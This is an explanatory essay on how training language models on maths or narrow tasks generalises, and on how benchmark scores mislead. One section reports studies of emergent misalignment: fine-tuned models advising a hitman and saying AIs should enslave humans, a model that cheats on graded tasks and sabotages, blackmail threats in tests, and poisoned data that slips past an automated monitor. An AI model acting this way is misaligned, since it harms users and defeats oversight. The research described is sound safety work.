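Bai and colleagues warn that some commercial models that can multiply long numbers may be relying on tools. To find out what a network has learned, researchers have to switch the tools off. With them on, a bare sum such as 4,867 + 9,358 tests little except whether the model uses the calculator. A word problem is a better test, because the model has to work out which calculation to do before it can use the calculator.

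## Does training a language model on mathematics improve its other abilities?

If a language model uses the same neurons to add numbers and to count months, practice at one might improve the other. To find out how far the benefits of practice extend, researchers train a model on one subject and test it on others. They often choose mathematics because problems are plentiful and a program can check the answers. In many of these experiments, the model also gets better at things it didn't practise, but it's much harder to tell whether the training taught it anything new.

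### Imitating solutions and earning rewards

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first compared more than 20 published models that did well at mathematics with the models they were developed from, using 12 benchmarks. Four benchmarks contained mathematics problems, four tested other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medical exams), and four covered tasks that needed little reasoning, including answering questions about a passage, following instructions and spotting made-up facts.

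To measure transfer, they first worked out the relative gain on each benchmark:

gain = (score after training − score before) ÷ score before

They then averaged the gains within each group and defined a Transferability Index:

index = (average gain in the other group ÷ average gain in mathematics) × 100

For example, suppose a model's mathematics score rises from 40 to 60, a gain of 50%, and its programming score rises from 50 to 55, a gain of 10%. Its index for programming is 20, because the programming gain is 20% of the mathematics gain. A negative index means the model got better at mathematics and worse at the other subject.

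In the main comparison, all nine models trained with supervised fine-tuning had a negative index on the tests that need little reasoning, while four of the five trained with reinforcement learning had a positive one. The contrast was weaker on other reasoning tests, because eight of the nine supervised models also had a positive index on those.

The audit didn't compare the two training methods from the same starting point, though. The reinforcement-learning models had all started from base models, which have only learned to predict text. Most of the supervised models had started from models that could already follow instructions well, so they had more ability to lose.

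Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with copies of one base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, all trained on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger Qwen model wrote solutions, and the researchers kept only those with the right final answer. One copy learned to reproduce long solutions written in the larger model's "thinking" mode, and another learned to reproduce solutions written without it. The reinforcement-learning copy was given no solutions. It generated 16 attempts at each problem, and training rewarded those that reached the right answer.

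| Average score (%) | Before training | Supervised, with thinking | Supervised, without thinking | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

(These are averages of the individual scores. The paper misprints two of them, including the 51.0, which it gives as 60.0.)

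The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on every group of tests. The copy trained to imitate long solutions became almost as good at mathematics but lost more than half its score on the tests that need little reasoning.

Most of the gains in other reasoning came from a single planning benchmark, on which the base model scored 10.7% and all three trained copies scored between 65% and 70%. The questions were multiple choice, so a score as low as 10.7% suggests that the base model often failed to give its answer in the expected form. Without this benchmark, the average gain on other reasoning was 9.5 percentage points for reinforcement learning and 0.9 for imitating long solutions. Reinforcement learning still did better, but the transfer was smaller than the overall averages suggest.

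The index can also mislead. The copy that learned from solutions without thinking had an index of 741.5 for other reasoning, by far the highest of the three, because it had improved so little at mathematics that the formula divided its other gains by a very small number.

### Why did the two methods differ?

Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model already produces some of the time, while supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate text from another source. Huan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning therefore changes the rest of the model less.

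Their best evidence comes from the words the models choose. They compared each trained copy's next-word probabilities with the base model's using KL divergence, a standard measure that is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. On instruction-following questions, it was 0.019 for reinforcement learning and 0.283 for supervised fine-tuning without thinking. In one test, which asked for an email resigning from a job, 14 tokens in the reinforcement-learning model's response had changed rank relative to the base model's preferences, compared with 158 in a supervised model's response. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", because the model had picked up a habit of second-guessing itself that is useful in a hard proof but unwanted in an email.

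They also measured how far the models' internal representations had shifted, but this explains less of the difference in scores. On the tests that need little reasoning, the average shift was almost the same for the model trained with reinforcement learning (36.9) and the one trained to imitate long solutions (38.2), yet the first scored 53.2% and the second 21.1%.

The number of altered parameters doesn't explain the difference either. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, found that training had changed about 98% of the parameters in each of the same three copies, by similar total amounts. They conclude that the aim of the training matters more than the size of the change.

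Bai and colleagues also tested five skills separately: calculating, listing all the possibilities, simulating a process, recalling facts and finding errors. Supervised fine-tuning tended to produce uneven results. In a 4-billion-parameter model, it roughly tripled the score for finding errors in mathematics but lowered the scores for listing and simulating. Reinforcement learning produced more even results. But on questions that need little reasoning, both kinds of mathematics training transferred weakly, and the absolute gains from reinforcement learning were limited. The two papers share an author and used the same models, so this isn't an independent confirmation of the earlier experiment.

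### Long solutions and short ones

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model's abilities. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, compared five approaches to mathematics training and tested the models on general reasoning in areas such as logic, science and programming.

| Training | General reasoning tests on which the model improved |
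|---|---|
| More pretraining on mathematical text (two models) | 6 of 8, and 4 of 8 |
| 10 million questions and answers in mathematics, science and engineering | 4 of 8 |
| Short solutions to mathematics problems (two models) | 2 of 8 each |
| 817 long solutions to mathematics problems | 6 of 6 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics (largest model) | 3 of 4 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the starting models and some of the tests differed. But Zhou and colleagues also ran a better-controlled test of solution length. They took 1,000 problems, mostly mathematical, whose long solutions included a lot of checking, and had GPT-4o shorten the solutions to an average of about 419 tokens. The model trained on the long solutions improved on five of six general reasoning tests, while the one trained on the short solutions got worse on five of the six. On a test of logical reading,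 the score was 65.4% before training, 73.9% after training on the long solutions and 59.6% after training on the short ones.

Both models were trained on the same problems, so the mathematical content can't explain the difference. The long solutions seem to have taught the model to write more and check its work, whatever the subject. The model trained on 817 long solutions, for example, went from writing about 440 tokens per graduate-level science question to almost 4,000.

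This conflicts less with the results of Huan and colleagues than it seems to, because Zhou and colleagues tested only reasoning, where working at length helps. Huan and colleagues found damage mostly on tasks like the resignation email.

Zhou and colleagues also tried three other popular training datasets, covering programming, reasoning and general knowledge. As with short mathematical solutions, none of them produced gains across a wide range of tasks.

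### The same answer in a different place

Some apparent transfer is a change in how models format their answers. Training on mathematics often rewards a model for putting its final answer in a box so that a program can easily find it. If the program that marks another subject also looks for a box, the trained model will score higher even if its answers are no better.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, scored the same outputs in two ways to measure how answer format affected the apparent gain from reinforcement learning. On one science question, the base model wrote that the correct answer was "B) 5 m/s", and the trained model put B in a box. Both were right, but a program that accepted only boxed answers marked only the trained model correct. Over 500 such questions, the gain from reinforcement learning was 30.6 percentage points with that program and 9.8 with one that accepted either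 format.

Across four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, 82% of the apparent gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics came from a change in answer format. The share was only about 2% in a pair with 32 billion parameters, whose base model already boxed its answers when asked. Lyu chose the prompts and which marking program to use for each test, so the 82% doesn't estimate how much of the gains published by other researchers came from format. But the result shows that a higher score after training on mathematics could reflect little improvement in ability, especially when the starting score was suspiciously low.

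### Puzzles and a game of Snake

Some researchers have reversed the experiment by training on something narrower and testing on mathematics. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but then his statement would be true, which is impossible. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

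They trained a model with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on fewer than 5,000 of these puzzles, each with three to seven people. Its accuracy on puzzles with eight people, which it hadn't practised, rose from 1% to 67%. Its score also rose by 125% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and by 38% on the easier AMC. These are relative gains, so 125% could mean going from 4% to 9%. The model's answers grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000, so it may have benefited from writing more, like the models that imitated long solutions.

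A similar experiment, *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025), used several kinds of puzzle and reported an average gain of 8.22% in mathematics. Performance improved most on problems of medium difficulty, and barely changed or fell slightly on easy arithmetic and the hardest competition problems. The paper suggests that easy problems need little more than routine calculation and the hardest need specialised tricks, neither of which the puzzles teach.

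In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) instead used games to train a model that accepts images as well as text. They trained it to play a version of Snake in which two snakes compete for apples on a 10 × 10 board, and to judge how far an object in a picture had rotated. The training contained no worked solutions, equations or diagrams. Afterwards, the model improved more on three tests of mathematics problems with pictures than MM-Eureka, a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics itself.

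The games did involve some mathematics, however. The instructions for Snake included hints, written by GPT-4o, such as finding the nearest apple by its "Manhattan distance", the number of steps along the grid. For a snake at (2, 3) and an apple at (5, 7), this is 3 + 4 = 7. Snake helped more with questions about coordinates, and the turning task helped more with questions about angles and lengths. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements would predict this, since each game shares parts with the questions it helped with. The result gives no reason to expect Snake to help with unrelated subjects such as tenancy law.

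### Learning mathematics from questions about code

Mathematical skill can also pass from one model to another through questions that have nothing to do with mathematics. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, studied on-policy distillation, in which a "student" model writes an answer and a "teacher" model grades every token. At each point, the training signal is

signal = log(teacher's probability for the token) − log(student's probability for the token)

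If the student assigns a token a probability of 30% and the teacher assigns it 60%, the signal is log 2, about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher assigns the token a lower probability than the student does, the signal is negative.

Student models trained only on programming or science questions approached their teacher's level in mathematics. Mathematics problems that the teacher failed on all four attempts were as useful for training as ones it always solved. Li and colleagues conclude that the student copies the teacher's way of reasoning rather than its answers to particular problems.

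This worked well mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model. A 14-billion-parameter teacher with a different base was better at mathematics than a 7-billion-parameter teacher with the student's base, but it produced a much weaker student. When the teacher was worse at science than the student, the student's science score fell, even if all the training questions were mathematical.

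These results are evidence that a model's abilities aren't stored separately. But they don't show that practice at programming creates mathematical skill, because the teacher already had that skill and the student got it by becoming more like the teacher. When the two share a base model, they start out similar, so the teacher's comments on a program may reveal most of the remaining differences between them.

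### Which subjects gain from the others?

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared subjects more systematically in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, using Guru, their collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and questions about tables. Models easily improved at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other subjects, but they improved substantially at logic, simulation and questions about tables only when trained on those directly.

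Cheng and colleagues point out that the three subjects that gained easily are also common in pretraining text. Training on mathematics may be enough to improve a model's programming if it was pretrained on millions of pages of code. But if the pretraining text included few puzzles of a certain kind, there may be little skill for mathematics training to bring out, so the model has to learn from the puzzles themselves. On this account, reinforcement learning can both make better use of existing skills and build missing ones.

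Other researchers are less optimistic about transfer. According to Lyu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the benefits of reinforcement learning were largely limited to the subjects in its training data.

### Did the training teach anything new?

A model trained on much of the Web has learned from text about programming, science and logic puzzles before its mathematics training begins. The mathematics training might therefore bring out abilities the model already has, without adding new ones. Researchers call this elicitation.

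In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report the most surprising evidence for elicitation. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, but replaced the reward for correct answers with worse and worse substitutes. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
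| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss gives the model no information about which ones are right. If random rewards can produce almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, most of that gain can't be due to such information.

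Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to this model's tendency to write out its reasoning as a computer program, although it had no way to run one. Answers written this way were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for other answers. Training with bad rewards raised their share from 65% of answers to over 90%.

If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, the switch to code would have added only about 8 of the 21 points. With 65% of answers using code, the expected score is 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4%, exactly where the model started. With 90%, it is 57.6%. The rest of the gain must have come from better answers of one kind or both, or from answers that were easier to mark.

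In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the consistent effect of random rewards to "clipping", a limit on how much one update can change a token's probability relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%. The limit for a token at 90% would be 108%, so clipping doesn't restrict its rise. Random increases and decreases therefore don't cancel out, and training can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

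### Replies to the coin toss

With other families of models, such as Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo, bad rewards usually produced little improvement or made the model worse. Shao and colleagues concluded that the outcome depends on what a model learned in pretraining, and warned researchers against drawing general lessons from Qwen alone. Logic-RL, the game experiment and the controlled comparison by Huan and colleagues all used Qwen models.

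Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data may also have included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) therefore proposes that bad rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with some memorisation. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, the substitute rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

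*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) compared correct, random and wrong rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in any model's training text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards. With random or wrong ones, it stayed roughly where it was or improved slightly and erratically. So random rewards aren't a general substitute for correct ones, and the information in correct rewards matters when a model can't rely on memorised answers.

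There are other proposed explanations besides memorisation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly make the model's choices less varied, so it more often gives the answers it was already likely to give. The review also describes an argument that clipping is too weak to explain the gains and that strong models outside the Qwen family can benefit too. The review leaves the question open, partly because the experiments used different prompts, settings and models.

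*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training a version of OLMo on strings of random tokens with random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The strings and rewards could not teach mathematics, but the instruction could still prompt the model to behave as it does when solving problems, and some of the random updates could then reinforce that behaviour. The paper proposes using this kind of training to find out how much ability a model has but doesn't normally show.

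An easier check is to give the base model a few worked examples in its prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning really improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the base model prompted this way. The examples don't change the base model's parameters, so they can't have taught it anything lasting.

### How many tries does the old model need?

Another way to test whether training has added a new ability is to give the original model more attempts. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, it will probably fail on a single try, but its chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Training that raises its success rate to 80% will greatly improve its score on a test that allows one try, even though the original model could already solve the problem.

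Yue and colleagues (2025) used this comparison. As Lyu summarises their results, models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when both had few attempts but fell behind when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training, as developers then practised it, didn't bring out fundamentally new patterns of reasoning. The base models' lead with many attempts also suggests that training had made some correct solutions rarer.

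The results on new arithmetic problems, however, are some evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned something from training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that after training with correct rewards, the model scored higher on these problems than the original model's best of 16 attempts. The Llama model in the same experiment didn't. But 16 attempts isn't many. An ability that appears in 5% of attempts would still be missing from a set of 16 about 44% of the time.

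I doubt there's a sharp line between eliciting and teaching. A language model gives almost every possible text at least a tiny probability, including the proof of a theorem it hasn't learned to prove. It would be silly to say that the model could already prove the theorem if it would take a trillion tries to produce the proof by luck, or that it couldn't if it would take 20.

### What can a well-read model tell us about transfer?

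An experiment can show that mathematics training raised a model's scores in other subjects if it includes a control copy trained on something else and marks both models' answers equally accurately. The scores don't reveal where the model's abilities in those subjects came from. A model that gets better at explaining tenancy law after practising algebra still learned the law from legal text.

A Qwen model that improves at programming after mathematics training already had broad knowledge before that training. It's quite possible that the same training would do nothing for programming in a network that had never seen a program. The results therefore give stronger support to the claim that broadly trained models can put their knowledge to wider use than to the claim that a narrow system can become broad through more practice.

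These results are still evidence against treating such a model's skill as if it were a calculator's. Even if the training only elicits abilities the model already has, a calculator has no such abilities, and no way for training in one subject to elicit them in another.

A more direct test would start with a model whose entire training text is known. Researchers could remove one subject from that text, train the model, and give one copy extra mathematics and another copy an equal amount of something else. They could then teach both copies the missing subject and see which learned it faster. This would measure how quickly a model learns something new, which is what Chollet calls intelligence. The experiments here mostly test what a model can do straight after training.

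## Can a narrow lesson change how a model behaves everywhere?

In Huan and colleagues' experiment, training a language model on mathematics changed how it wrote a resignation email. Narrow training can change a model's behaviour much more than that, affecting the advice it gives, the opinions it expresses and whether it tries to help or harm people. Some of these changes appear in subjects further from the training material than any skill reached in the transfer experiments.

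### From insecure code to hostile advice

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. For example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code does so but also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy.

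On new programming requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave hostile or harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It suggested that a bored user experiment with expired medicines, and that a user fed up with her husband hire a hitman. When asked for its thoughts about AI, it said that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. An AI system is *misaligned* if it doesn't behave as its developers and users intend.

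The researchers measured the effect with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another model judge how harmful the answers were. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed the effect much less. Because the researchers selected the questions, these figures don't measure how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

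Betley and colleagues also trained three kinds of control model. One learned from secure code. Another learned from the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, such as for teaching. A third learned to comply with harmful requests. None became misaligned in the same way.

The requested insecure code is the most informative control because only the reason for writing the code differed. Giving students a flawed program for a security lesson is helpful, but slipping the same flaw into a customer's program is not. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect depends on the apparent intent behind the answers. Other researchers have since used the same idea as a remedy. According to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), an unwanted trait may spread less if the training prompts describe it.

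The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and even mathematics. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

### Old bird names and country music

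Harmless training material can also change a model's behaviour broadly. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a follow-up in which some of the same researchers trained a model to give birds their nineteenth-century names. The model began to behave like a nineteenth-century person in general, and its output included the claim that a woman's proper place is in the home.

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose. The model's answers also moved to the right on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Training on left-leaning answers to the same questions moved it to the left. Its opinions on neutral matters, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

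They got an even stronger result by training on 100 questions about music, answered in the voice of a conservative, working-class American who likes country songs. On prompts that probe for hard-right views, the original model scored 0.09 for extremity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model trained on economics scored 0.28 and the one trained on music scored 0.65. The music answers conveyed a whole personality, so the model had more to learn from than a list of songs.

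Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt without fine-tuning it. Its answers moved in the same direction, but less far. So the model must already have associated these economic views with views on other subjects, and fine-tuning increased the association's effect on its answers.

### Why a character may be easier to learn than a rule

The leading explanation of emergent misalignment has three steps:

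1. Before fine-tuning, a language model learns to predict text by and about all sorts of people, so it learns to imitate many characters, including malicious ones.
2. Fine-tuning strengthens whatever makes the training answers more likely. A malicious character is much more likely than a helpful one to hide a flaw in someone's code, so training strengthens the malicious character.
3. That character also has a way of talking about marriage, money and politics, so the model's answers on those subjects change as well.

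Bayes' theorem gives a rough picture of why this could happen. Suppose the odds that the model is playing a malicious character are 1 to 999, and that malicious characters write insecure code 90% of the time while helpful ones do so 1% of the time. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds by 90, so after two of them the odds are about 8 to 1 in favour of malice. But if the user asks for insecure code, both kinds of character are about equally likely to write it. The odds then hardly move, which fits the control result.

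A helpful character who secretly writes insecure code, but does nothing else wrong, would explain the examples just as well as a malicious one. We can't tell them apart by adding more examples, so the malicious character remains the more likely explanation if it was more likely to begin with. It probably was, because people write far more about villains than about otherwise helpful programmers with this one fault. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but it may similarly favour a broad change the model is already prepared for over a narrow one it would have to learn.

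Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into patterns called features, to look for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad answers. One of these, which they named the "toxic persona", is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed much of the misalignment.

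Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. When they strengthened a single feature, an aligned model gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

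Emergent misalignment also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers. A reward is a single number, which contains much less information than a written answer. It's hard to see how it could teach a model a complete malicious character, but it could easily strengthen one the model already had. In their written reasoning, some of the trained models referred to playing a "bad boy persona".

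The effect is also easy to reverse. Training a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training it on a similar number of good answers about health cut the rate to 0.5%. This looks more like switching between existing behaviours than learning and unlearning thousands of separate facts.

The explanation also implies that it should be hard to train a model to do only the narrow bad thing. Graham and colleagues cite a study by Soligo and colleagues, which found that the broad solution is easier for a model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to try to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong example.

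A narrower solution can exist, though. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, 2026) kept more of the bad behaviour within the trained subject by adjusting only the last three layers of the network. As with multiplication, ordinary training can fail to find a solution that the network can represent.

### How far does the change spread?

After fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave villainous answers to the selected questions only a fifth of the time, whereas you'd expect them for nearly every question if the training had simply turned the model into a villain. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is ordinary generalisation, which weakens with distance from the training examples.

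To test this, they measured how similarly the original model represented each test prompt and the average training prompt. The further apart the two were, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average correlation was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training material, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance rose. When they instead told models in the prompt to be evil, harm had no consistent relationship with distance. They also cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half, on average, by changing the format of the training material but not its content, for example by turning medical advice into code.

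The researchers don't think one internal setting controls misalignment. They identified the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponded to misalignment after training on insecure code. Removing that direction from a copy trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the direction found in the medical copy itself reduced the rate from 4.5% to 1.3%.

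This is a strong objection to the idea of a single evil character, but a weaker one to the idea that models reuse characters they already have. Wang and colleagues had already found that different training material strengthened different mixtures of features, several of them related to sarcasm. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning on harmful material also makes a model worse at keeping its characters distinct.

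Mukherjee and colleagues show that the amount of spread is often predictable. They trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and measured how often they did so in others. They converted each rate to a position on a bell curve, where 50% is 0 and 84% is 1, and found that the results for each pair of subjects fell close to a line:

position in the other subject = *a* + *b* × position in the trained subject

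The slope, *b*, measures how much one rate changes with the other. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 20% of home-repair questions. If more training raises the medical rate to 84%, the home-repair rate rises to about 37% with a slope of 0.5 and to about 56% with a slope of 1.

Flattery spread almost completely, with rates in other subjects close to the rate in the trained one. Unsafe advice spread less, and by different amounts in different models. After training on bad advice about extreme sports, the slope for medical questions was 0.16 in one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 in the other four. Common adjustments such as a lower learning rate mostly moved a model along its line, so they reduced the spread only by making the model learn less of the trained behaviour.

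Some lessons change a model's behaviour in only one kind of situation. Astral Codex Ten describes a study from August 2026 in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on faulty tasks that encouraged cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks, but still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It would do such things only if the researchers told it that it was being graded and made the grader clearly visible. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* cites an earlier experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat in a similar way also engaged in sabotage.

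OpenAI saw a milder case in its own products. Its *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company had unknowingly given high rewards for metaphors about creatures when training ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. Later models started mentioning goblins in other settings too. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The habit had spread, but Nerdy responses still averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

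### Can people see the change coming?

Inspecting the training data may not be enough to predict these effects. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Anthropic's Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found that data can look harmless to an automated monitor and still make a small research model misaligned. The test was deliberately one-sided and covered only one of several defences, so it doesn't measure how often such data turn up by accident.

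Training on lists of numbers can change how a model behaves more broadly. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on number sequences generated by a misaligned model can make another model misaligned, even after researchers remove numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

According to Astral Codex Ten, some people in AI safety hoped that if a few bad examples can make a model broadly malicious, a few good ones might make it broadly decent. The misaligned GPT-4o recovered quickly, which is encouraging, but it had been well behaved until shortly before then. Anthropic had less success when it tried to stop Claude from blackmailing people in tests. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*, the company reports that examples of safe behaviour had only a small effect,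 and that examples which also showed good reasons for that behaviour worked better.

### Conduct and competence

A calculator has no characters for a narrow lesson to strengthen. Some of its parts are shared, so a fault in its adding circuit could also spoil its multiplication, but the damage would be limited to arithmetic. A lesson about code can change the advice a language model gives about marriage. These experiments therefore support the objection that a calculator is a poor guide to learning systems.

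Competence may not spread in the same way. A model that has read thousands of stories about villains needs little new information to talk like one, but a model that has never learned tenancy law can't answer questions about it correctly. The political views expressed by Graham and colleagues' models changed, while their scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, stayed within one percentage point of the original. Opinions about economics teach no mathematics, so this didn't test whether skills transfer, but it shows that a model's outlook can shift a great deal while an ability barely changes.

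The closest parallel among skills is elicitation, which also depends on earlier broad training. Training Wei's adding network on wrong sums would make it bad at addition but couldn't make it hostile, because it has never learned anything about people.

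## When does a high score overstate or understate what a system can do?

Most of the evidence about what language models can do, including whether mathematics training helps with other subjects, comes from test scores. This gives sceptics a better argument than the comparison with a calculator, because a system may have answered the test questions by a method that works on very little else. A score of 95% on a test of "mathematical reasoning" shows only that the system answered most of those questions correctly, though people will credit it with mathematical reasoning. A sceptic can take a learning system with an excellent score, change the questions slightly and show that the score falls sharply.

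Researchers have done this many times. They have also found systems that failed a test mainly because of how someone had set it up.

### How scores get inflated

The simplest way for a score to overstate a system's ability is for the test questions to end up in the training text. If a model can solve 40% of new problems like those on a 100-question benchmark, but has memorised the answers to 30 of them, it will get those 30 right plus about 28 of the other 70, for a score of about 58%. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training stopped, and much worse on later ones. The later problems could have been harder, but leaked answers are the more likely explanation.

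A high score may overstate what a model can do even if the exact questions were removed from its training text. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argues that the performance of the best reasoning models still depended on how much relevant knowledge their training had covered, and that this creates new forms of contamination. A model that has practised thousands of similar puzzles may have a big advantage on a test without having seen any of its questions.

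A system can also score well by relying on a shortcut. The Yale Review describes a network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. It was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because rulers appeared more often in the training photographs of malignant lesions. The network would presumably do worse in a clinic that included a ruler in every photograph or in none.

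A test with no leaks or shortcuts may still cover much less than its name suggests. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for how well a score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78% came with a definition of what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% included statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty in their comparisons of results.

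The AIME competition doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A high AIME score therefore doesn't predict how a model will do with awkward numbers. A model could seem brilliant at mathematics and still be bad at arithmetic, which a calculator does well.

Comparing tests can help show what they measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate with each other and be distinguishable from scores on tests of something else. If scores on a "mathematics" test track reading scores as closely as they track other mathematics scores, the test may be measuring how well models understand long questions.

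### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. But he couldn't explain the ellipses or use them for much besides predicting orbits. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained them and applied to many other problems. So there are at least two ways to score very well at predicting orbits, and one is far more general than the other.

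Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested which kind of method a transformer learns. They simulated 10 million solar systems, wrote each one out as a sequence of positions, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions scored above 0.9999 on R², a measure of fit where 1 is perfect.

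Newton's law is

force ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ ÷ *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. If you double the distance, the force falls to a quarter.

A network that used this law to predict orbits should need very few examples to learn to report the force. Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the network to output forces instead of positions, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

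They then fine-tuned it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. They did this for five separate samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One of them was

force ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁))

This formula doesn't include distance. Since cos(cos(*x*)) is always between 0.54 and 1, it also implies that the force on any planet is less than twice the force on any other. The problem was solvable, because a comparison model led to the correct law in all five samples when it received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

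Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The networks had learned enough about the board to choose legal moves nearly every time. But when the researchers fine-tuned one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one.

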